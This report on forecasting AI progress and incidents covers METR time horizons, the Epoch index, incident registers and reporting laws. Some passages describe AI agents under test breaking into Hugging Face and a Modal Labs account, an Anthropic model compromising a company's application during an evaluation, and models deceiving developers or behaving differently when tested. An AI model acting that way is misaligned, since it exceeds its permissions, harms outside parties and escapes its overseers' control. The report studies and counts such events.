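To find a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it had few. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the number that take a person eight hours or more rose only from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts that model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Two and a half months earlier, Opus 4.5 had held the record at about five hours.

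*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how much a shortage of long tasks can distort a fitted time horizon. The paper covers tasks that the model must answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. The original suite had too few long tasks, and the fitted horizon was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of two to 96 hours, and assuming that the model would fail them all, lowered it to about 19 minutes.

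In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A service that wanted its targets to last would do better to forecast the 80% horizon, which stays measurable for longer because it falls on shorter tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that May's new entry, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, had an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes. The 80% record in April was 1.5 hours.

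On 20 November 2026, METR published a set of longer, more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR can therefore measure strong models again, but most of the human times in the new set are estimates, since few people can be paid to spend weeks on a test. An estimate is weaker evidence than a timed attempt.

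The new set also includes work that no program can grade. In one task, models designed AI evaluations, which METR's staff then judged. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the evaluations useful, although the newest models reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" it a year earlier. Human graders can track progress on such tasks, but there are so few of them that a forecaster has little to extrapolate from.

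The growth rate of AI time horizons can be estimated more reliably than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through METR's whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate. A service could therefore forecast the ratio of next year's horizon to this year's, on the same tasks, with more confidence than the number of hours.

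The measured rate of progress depends on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth over a year from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. A forecast question therefore has to specify which version of the task set will be used to resolve it. Otherwise, a forecaster may lose because METR added tasks.

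### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids relying on any single set of tasks by combining many. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI links them through models that have taken more than one. The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach. For each model and benchmark, the expected score is

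score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the scores alone, then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's example is a pair of benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. The last row applies the formula to a model at 174:

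| Capability | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | over 99% |

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which took the record from GPT-6 Astra at 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied it. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate.

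A forecaster can use the trend and the slopes to predict how long a benchmark will last. Going from an expected score of 20% to one of 80% takes about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that is two and a half years for WeirdML and 11 months for ARC-AGI. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, as one would expect if their slopes fall between these two.

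An index can outlive its benchmarks only if someone keeps adding harder ones. Epoch AI publishes each score with a 90% interval, and saturated benchmarks do little to narrow it. Under Epoch AI's noise model, the error in estimating a model's index score from its WeirdML result is about 1.7 times as large at 174 as at 145. For ARC-AGI, it is about ten times as large. Epoch AI also leaves out any model without at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, so the best models would be the first to drop out if harder benchmarks were added too slowly.

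Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so a new result can also change the scores of older models. Epidemic forecasters have the same problem when hospitals report late, and their solution would work here too. They settle each question by the value published on a stated date.

### Contamination, settings and unreleased models

*Contamination* happens when a model has seen test questions or close copies of them during training. Sarma and colleagues report documented cases across widely used benchmarks. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, and most models score about the same whether or not the public ones are counted. But Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40% when METR left out the public tasks, because the model had scored very well on one group of them. Those high scores might reflect contamination or a real strength in that kind of work.

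Keeping the questions secret does not fully solve the problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that public descriptions reveal the topics of many METR tasks, and that one version of the set had only six tasks in the range of two to four hours, mostly cybersecurity contests. A developer could raise its model's measured horizon by training on such contests, even without intending to. METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations that developers can train models on any kind of task a program can mark, so tests made of such tasks tend to overstate the ability of models that have practised on similar ones.

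Evidence from ordinary work suggests that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI models can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside the companies. By Faisal's account of the analysis, the horizons at 80% success were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models from their index scores were 33 and 41 times as long. Those estimates convert one benchmark measure into another, so part of the gap may come from the conversion, and impossible requests among the real tasks would widen it further. Even so, the gap is too large to be a rounding error, and a service should not describe a benchmark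 horizon as the length of job an AI can take over.

Results also depend on effort and tools. METR chooses an agent's software after trying several options on a small group of practice tasks, and it checks whether the agent was allowed to process enough text. A developer reporting its own scores makes these choices in its own favour, and may allow several attempts. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task. With three independent tries, it would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time, and on the curve in the earlier example its horizon would rise from four hours to about 15. The real gain would be smaller, since GPT-5 always failed some tasks however often it tried. Epoch AI lists a like-for-like way to compare scores among the things that still need to be built. Until it exists, a service should settle its questions only by independent runs, and each question should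 state the number of attempts, the tools and the spending allowed. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

Some models can't be tested by anyone outside the company that developed them, which makes their capabilities harder to track. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, 47 days later. If the best time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about a third in that time. The evaluation relied mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the text. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

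dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two unnamed models on a graph in the redacted assessment shared dates with public models and differed from them by 1.6 to 1.7 index points, about three weeks of progress at that graph's trend. If these are versions of the public models, as dprkay assumes, the gap is small, but it does not include the weeks or months for which a company may use a finished model before releasing it. Forecasters should therefore say whether a target covers public models or all models, because only the public ones can be checked on time.

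Public models can go unmeasured too. METR needs at least a week or two for an evaluation and does not promise to cover every release. Its page has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon. The longest horizon published by the end of the year therefore depends partly on which models METR has time to evaluate.

### What an analysis of AI would contain

An AI forecasting service would need a monthly estimate of current AI capability, like the estimate of current conditions that weather forecasters use to start each run. For each leading model, it could give the 50% and 80% horizons, the index score, results on a few dangerous skills such as breaking into networks, and the success rate on a sample of real work. It would also include an estimate for the strongest unreleased model and a range for every number.

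The ranges would be wide. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers about 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the latest rate. Combining the measurement with the trend, as weather centres combine observations with the last forecast, would narrow the range. If the trend were typically off by half a doubling, the new measurement would get a weight of a little over a fifth, and the combined estimate would have a 95% range of a factor of about 1.8 either way. But the half-doubling is a guess, because nobody has the record of scored forecasts needed to estimate it. Combining the two also would not correct errors in the human completion times, which affect both the trend and the measurement, or account for the gap between benchmarks and real work.

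The analysis would be precise enough to show that AI had improved over a year, but usually not to rank two models released in the same month.

### One index or separate skills

One argument for forecasting a single index is that benchmarks tend to agree. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, so models that did well on one mostly did well on another. The figure was 0.68 even for benchmarks from different fields. An index also gives forecasters one long series instead of the dozens of short ones that individual benchmarks would provide, and a developer would find it harder to train for 41 tests than for one.

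However, a capability index doesn't measure harm. A hospital's security team wants to know whether agents can get into its network, and it can't learn that from a rise in the index from 174 to 180. Rankings can also correlate highly because newer models are better at most things, so a dangerous skill could still jump ahead of the others. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields but different time horizons in each, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The weakness on tasks that need judgement also suggests that capability varies between tasks.

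A service concerned with harm would do better to forecast separate skills, using the index as a baseline. Epoch AI already publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark. The service could forecast the index, read off the score it implies for a hacking test, and ask its forecasters to predict the actual score more accurately. If they could not, it could drop the separate forecast. If models' actual hacking scores were consistently higher than the implied ones, hacking skill would be running ahead of general progress, and the service would have reason to test it more often.

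## Counting AI incidents so that they can be forecast

A rise in hacking scores would be evidence that AI agents could break into a hospital's network. To forecast harm, a service also needs to know how often agents actually do such things, and to find out soon afterwards. The public registers that come closest to recording this are the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both rely mainly on news reports.

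### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an *AI incident* as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Four kinds of harm count: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms.

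A *near miss* is an event in which harm came close but did not happen, so it counts as a hazard under the OECD's definition. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix reportedly drove onto light-rail tracks, and its passenger got out. But the hazard category is much wider than near misses. The OECD's monitor also has an entry for OpenAI's decision to dissolve the team that monitored catastrophic risks, on the grounds that the change plausibly made future incidents more likely (OECD, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, 2026). A total that includes hazards therefore counts company reorganisations along with near misses.

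The AI Incident Database uses a different definition, which covers any alleged harm or "near harm" in which an AI system is implicated (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The robotaxi on the tracks is an incident in that database but would be a hazard in the OECD's monitor, so a forecast of "AI incidents next quarter" means little unless it specifies which database it uses.

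Near misses would help forecasters because they usually outnumber accidents, which gives forecasters more outcomes to score their predictions against. Sidhu and colleagues report that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons for the United States from nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, and discusses both near misses and whether reporting should be mandatory or voluntary.

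### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database added 101 records between August and October 2025, according to Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*. It added 108 in the next three months, 109 in the three after that, and 148 between May and July 2026. The last increase was 36%, but Atherton (2026), in the *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July, warns against reading the records as a sign that AI was doing more harm. After seeing reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards, which produced a cluster of Kosovo records. Of the first 122 records in the May to July batch, only about a third describe events from those months, and one is dated January 2020.

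The OECD's monitor is automated. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards groups that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models also label each article, and the majority label among a group's articles can overturn the group's label. Another model then writes the summary and checks whether the event matches an existing entry. The OECD warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be counted as a separate event.

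The two registers differ greatly in size. The OECD's monitor grew by about 600 entries a month, from about 13,664 in late February 2026 to about 17,629 in mid-September. The AI Incident Database grew by about 43 a month between February and July. The OECD's description of its method gives the monitor's average as around 10 new entries a day in one place and 30 in another, but the list grew by about 20 a day. A forecaster could not safely use any of these figures as a baseline without knowing which entries were new events and which were old ones the OECD had reclassified.

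The OECD usually presents its trends as shares. The OECD notes on its website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) compares the shares of coverage that 14 themes receive. The share of incidents can fall because harm has become rarer or because journalists are writing more about other AI topics, such as its effect on the stock market.

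Neither register can include harm that nobody reports, and the companies miss some too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### Why a count is not a risk

Three quantities determine the number of incidents in a register:

reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents reported

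Suppose reported incidents rise from 20 to 40 a year while use triples. If the share of incidents reported stays the same, the rate per unit of use has fallen by a third, from 20 to 13.3. But journalists may have become more interested in AI. If they reported a quarter of incidents in the first year and half in the second, there were 80 actual incidents each year, and the rate fell by two thirds. If they instead reported half in the first year and a quarter in the second, actual incidents rose from 40 to 160, and the rate rose by a third. The same two counts are therefore consistent with AI becoming much safer or more dangerous.

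Reporting delays also make counts for the most recent months too low. A nowcast can correct for this, as it does for late hospital reports. If 60% of a month's incidents are usually known by now, 12 reports imply about 20 incidents. Even if the 60% is exactly right, chance alone leaves a 95% range of about 14 to 29. If the true share is 40%, the estimate should have been 30.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to correct for all three distortions. They used incidents from the AI Incident Database, which then held 1,200 incidents and about 5,300 reports, and first estimated how many recent incidents had yet to appear. For self-driving cars, the mean delay between an incident and its report was 170 days. The curve they fitted to the delays implies that half the reports arrive within about 17 days, 59% within 30 days and 82% within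 six months. A few very late reports pull the mean far above the median.

This correction assumes that future delays will resemble past ones. An editor who works through a backlog violates that assumption by adding many old incidents at once, with delays of years. The model would then adjust last month's count upward by too much, even if journalists were reporting new incidents as quickly as before.

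Next, Abraham and colleagues divided the counts by a measure of exposure. For cars, they used the miles driven autonomously in California. Nobody records the use of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI), so they substituted the number of "stars" that users had given eight software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and halved each star's weight every 24 months. Finally, they adjusted the deepfake counts for media attention, using the frequency of Google searches for "deepfake". Searches may rise because deepfake fraud has increased, so this adjustment could remove some of the real change.

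### Self-driving cars, where someone checked

Abraham and colleagues could test their method on self-driving cars because California collects better data on them than anyone collects on other uses of AI. Every company testing the cars on the state's public roads must report any collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and report its autonomous miles every year.

The news-based record contained 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, and 57% of the months had none. From January 2019 the database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised it to 0.20 at most, which was not statistically significant. (The paper counts 85 months in this period, which has only 74, so its exact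 figures deserve some caution.)

The two records sometimes moved in opposite directions. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions fell to almost nothing in the DMV's data, while incidents in the database rose because the press covered the story. A forecaster relying on the database would have concluded that the roads had become more dangerous.

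Incidents per mile gave a more reassuring picture than raw counts, but the evidence is weak. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile declined, which Abraham and colleagues take as a sign that the counts reflected growing use rather than growing danger. However, the decline was not statistically significant, and their incident count includes incidents outside California, while their mileage covers only California.

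The car data suggest a baseline that any forecaster of monthly incidents would have to beat. Counted by the date of the incident, the monthly numbers vary about as much as independent random events would, with a variance 1.2 times the mean. Counted by the date of the report, they vary far more, because one crash can set off dozens of articles. Abraham and colleagues forecast about 0.8 incidents a month for the following year, with a 95% range from −0.9 to 2.5. A standard model for counts of independent events cannot produce negative counts. With the same average, it gives a baseline of a 45% chance of no incidents in a month, 36% of one, 14% of two and 5% of three or more.

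### Phases and expert panels

Instead of a precise rate, Abraham and colleagues propose declaring which of six phases a type of incident is in, much as health agencies declare the phase of an epidemic:

| Phase | Pattern |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents, perhaps because nobody has detected them |
| Rare occurrence | Sporadic incidents at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use |
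| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate stays high and countermeasures have not reduced it |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but less often and with milder effects |
| Rare, mitigated | Infrequent, mild incidents under working controls |

Each phase would call for a different response, from monitoring to audits and mandatory reporting. A model would also give the probability of moving from one phase to another. In the paper's hypothetical example, a type of incident that is now rare has a 65% chance of staying rare and a 30% chance of entering rapid expansion. A forecasting service could score these probabilities, provided someone independent declared the phase at the end of the forecast period.

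The statistics alone were not enough to make those declarations. Abraham and colleagues applied the same rules to the AI Incident Database and to the DMV's collision data, and the two gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Sean McGregor, who developed the database, is a co-author of the paper, so the criticism does not come from a rival.

Abraham and colleagues therefore want panels of experts to make the declarations, with the statistics as one input. To show how, they read news reports on self-driving cars, excluding Tesla's because a human supervises them, and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident there in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and Cruise's departure after October 2023. Two of these matched important shifts in the DMV data. This is weak evidence for panels, because the researchers convened none, already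 knew the history and had access to the DMV data. A fairer test would be to ask outside experts to declare phases from the news reports alone, then compare their answers with the DMV data.

There is no official record of deepfake incidents to check against. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Since 2021, the median delay before a report has been one day, so late reporting matters much less than it does for cars. The raw counts surged in 2023, but after the adjustments, the rate rose in March 2022 and stayed high for all 43 remaining months. This pattern held when they varied the exposure measure's half-life and the statistical settings, but these tests can't show that GitHub stars measure how many people make deepfakes.

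The label also involved judgement. The paper's six-phase rules put recent deepfake incidents in the "endemic, mitigated" phase, but Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" because no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. That is a reasonable choice, but anyone forecasting the label would have needed to predict that they would depart from the rules.

### One break-in, counted several ways

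In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A forecasting service for AI risk would most want to count such events, but the registers record this one as different numbers of incidents.

The AI Incident Database has one record of the Hugging Face break-in, *Incident 1604* (2026), supported by 12 reports. The OECD's monitor has at least six entries for it. The first, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July. Three more followed within a week, and another on 6 August. The sixth, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), dated 6 September, combines the break-in with the takeover of a German programming site. Extra entries are to be expected under the OECD's four-day rule when news keeps coming out for weeks.

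One could also count victims, since the agents compromised a customer account at Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face. Or one could count the agents that took part, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates at about 700. Another possible unit is the agent action, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of them. If a service had forecast one to four break-ins by AI agents that quarter, this event alone would have fallen within the range, just above it or far above it, depending on the unit.

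The most useful unit to count is probably the episode, meaning everything that follows from one cause in one developer's systems until someone stops it. The service could then publish the numbers of victims and agents as measures of severity. The AI Incident Database does something similar by grouping "variants" with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first reported incident. Applied strictly, though, that rule would count a failure that recurs every month only once. A service should start a new episode whenever the failure recurs after the developer has said it is fixed.

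Databases can also date the same incident differently. The AI Incident Database uses 11 July for this one, while one of the OECD's entries, *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears*, gives 22 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July, and outside researchers published a reconstruction on 25 September. Anyone settling a forecast on 15 July would have recorded no break-in. A service should therefore assign incidents to the quarter in which they began, but wait perhaps 90 days after the quarter ends before settling the forecast.

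The registers' categories would not isolate attacks that AI agents carry out without instructions. The OECD classed the break-in as a disruption of critical infrastructure. Atherton's roundup puts it in a group of 11 records on agents, cybersecurity and misuse, which also includes a criminal enterprise that allegedly used Google's Gemini to build phishing sites. Someone forecasting how often uninstructed attacks happen would have to sort that group by hand.

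Exposure is the hardest part to measure. According to METR, OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, then 3.5% of them joined the attack. That percentage is a poor guide to the next test because the agents were in contact and influenced one another, so their chances of attacking were not independent. A better denominator would be the number of large tests of this kind that AI companies run, but only the companies know it. Figures on public use would miss the event altogether because the agents were taking an internal test. The AI Incident Database also records a similar incident involving an Anthropic research model, which reportedly compromised a real company's application during a cybersecurity evaluation in July.

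*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026), a concept paper, suggests a way to get the denominator for a failure rate. Institutions such as hospitals and banks would record routine uses of AI as well as failures, in a standard form with eight fields, including the task, the level of risk, the AI's conclusion and whether a human expert overrode it. A forecaster could then calculate failures per thousand decisions. The scheme still needs testing at scale, and it would not cover agents working without an expert, as the agents at Hugging Face were.

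### What the reporting laws supply

Mandatory reporting made it possible to count incidents involving self-driving cars, so new incident-reporting laws might do the same for the rest of AI. But the three best-known laws have high thresholds for reporting, and little information will be published under them.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues list four events that qualify. Tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model count only if someone dies or is injured. The other two are harm from a catastrophic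 risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so probably only the deception category could apply to it.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. A forecaster would therefore get one number a year, which could well be zero.

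New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of an incident but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. An earlier version would have tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, so the final law should produce more reports.

In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 for other cases. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 73 applies to little for now. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents since August 2025. These reports go to the authorities, and the Act does not require anyone to publish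 them.

A service could still use such data if a regulator published quarterly counts by category, with incident dates but without company names. Abraham and colleagues also recommend reporting deadlines of 24 hours to 15 days, depending on severity, and legal protection for companies that disclose near misses. The most serious gap for a forecaster is the lack of exposure data. California's car companies must report their miles along with their collisions, but none of these three laws requires AI companies to report how many hours their agents ran.

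## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

There are official figures for checking forecasts of AI test scores and company revenue, but no official count of AI incidents. Since the end of 2024, people who forecast scores and revenue have published enough dated figures for a first test of the second premise, that forecasts beat simple baselines at a useful lead time. The baselines are "no change" and a line drawn through recent results.

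### 421 forecasters on the year 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter on AI, asked its readers to forecast eleven things for the end of that year. The 421 respondents were not a neutral sample, since half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The table lists the seven questions that asked for a number, with the outcomes reported by Epoch AI.

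| Target | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
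| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers and technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Three of the starting values (RE-Bench, SWE-bench and FrontierMath) include OpenAI's o3 model. AI Digest updated its reference figures several weeks after opening the survey, so some respondents worked from older ones.

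The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of "no change" on all five tests. On FrontierMath it missed by less than one point, while "no change" would have missed by 17. On SWE-bench it missed by seven points, compared with nine for "no change". The RE-Bench forecast may have been accurate partly by luck, because the result comes from one Google model on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher.

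The least accurate forecast of a test score was for Cybench, and it was 20 points too low. Epoch AI suggests two reasons, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts. Some expected a hard test to stay hard and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores, since these would bring scrutiny.

The forecasters' revenue estimates were too low by nearly a factor of two. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and their starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Extending the trend from the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would still have given too low a forecast, since tripling it gives $19.2 billion and revenue grew 4.8-fold. Their forecasts of public concern missed by about 1.4 percentage points, while assuming no change would have missed by about 0.2.

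The other four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for tracking catastrophic risks, then rated models in four areas from low to critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the rating for model autonomy would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high. All three happened. The Brier score is

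(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.2575

which is slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by saying 50% every time. Three questions prove almost nothing, though. If the three medians had been exactly the true chances, and the events independent, the forecasters would still have scored this badly or worse about 40% of the time. And if the one surprise, the biological rating, had gone the other way, their score would have been 0.124. (The fourth area, persuasion, never produced an answer.)

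Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest. Those who expected them later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. So this survey gives no reason to trust someone's forecast of next year's scores because of when they expect AGI, or to trust their AGI date because they forecast scores well.

### The expert panel

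Unlike AI Digest, whose respondents chose themselves, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) recruits its members. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the panel since the summer of 2025. Roughly once a month, it asks new questions of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and members of the public. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of the research on superforecasters, is the institute's chief scientist. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can track how their opinions change. When it repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040 nine months later, the superforecasters who answered both times had raised their estimate by 0.39 points on a ten-level scale, and the experts by 0.20.

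LEAP's early capability forecasts were too low. In a wave that closed on 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the best score that AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss looks less dramatic given how small the test is, since each problem adds almost seven points. A reader commenting on the report pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that the previous leaders had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them.

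The spring 2026 survey wave opened on 20 April, when the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and three days before it closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for the early Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's year-end forecast and close to the other two, although some panellists had presumably answered before they could see it.

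METR's November results come from its new task set, so no later 80% figure is directly comparable. Naam's comparison of benchmark horizons with work inside OpenAI and Google gives an indirect estimate. Converted from the models' index scores, it implies 80% horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's model and six for Google's. If METR's year-end figure is near these, the experts' forecasts will have been too low by a factor of about two.

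METR's time horizon measurements are uncertain enough to make it hard to judge how accurate the forecasts were. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks alone often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in both directions. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. An adjustment of that size would have put May's figure above the experts' 3.4 hours on the day METR published it.

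### Which trend line?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a LEAP panellist. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly, as what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

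His largest miss was on FrontierMath. In August 2025 he forecast a best score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents had earlier correctly forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Three of his five formal forecasts have stayed within his stated ranges, and the other two were too low. One of those three was a median of $225 billion for the leading companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026, and the actual figure may still fall below that median but within his range.

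Todd is assessing his own forecasts and chose which ones to show, so his ranking of the groups is suggestive at best. His explanation of why he was wrong is more useful. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older, slower trend, and he often forecast a value halfway between the two. He also treated percentage points as equal steps. On the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 18%, but he had treated it as closer to going from 10% to 12%. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

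The choice between the two trends accounts for a good part of LEAP's miss as well. Start from the 1.5 hours of 20 April and extend the line to 31 December:

| Assumption or forecaster | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months (the trend since 2019) | 3.4 hours |
| Median expert | 3.4 hours |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days (METR's estimate since 2023) | 5.8 hours |
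| Todd | 6 hours |

The doubling times come from the 50% horizon, but METR finds the two trends very similar. Whatever their reasoning, the experts' median forecast was about what extrapolating the old trend would have given, while Todd's forecast matched the new trend. In October, he judged his forecast to be on track.

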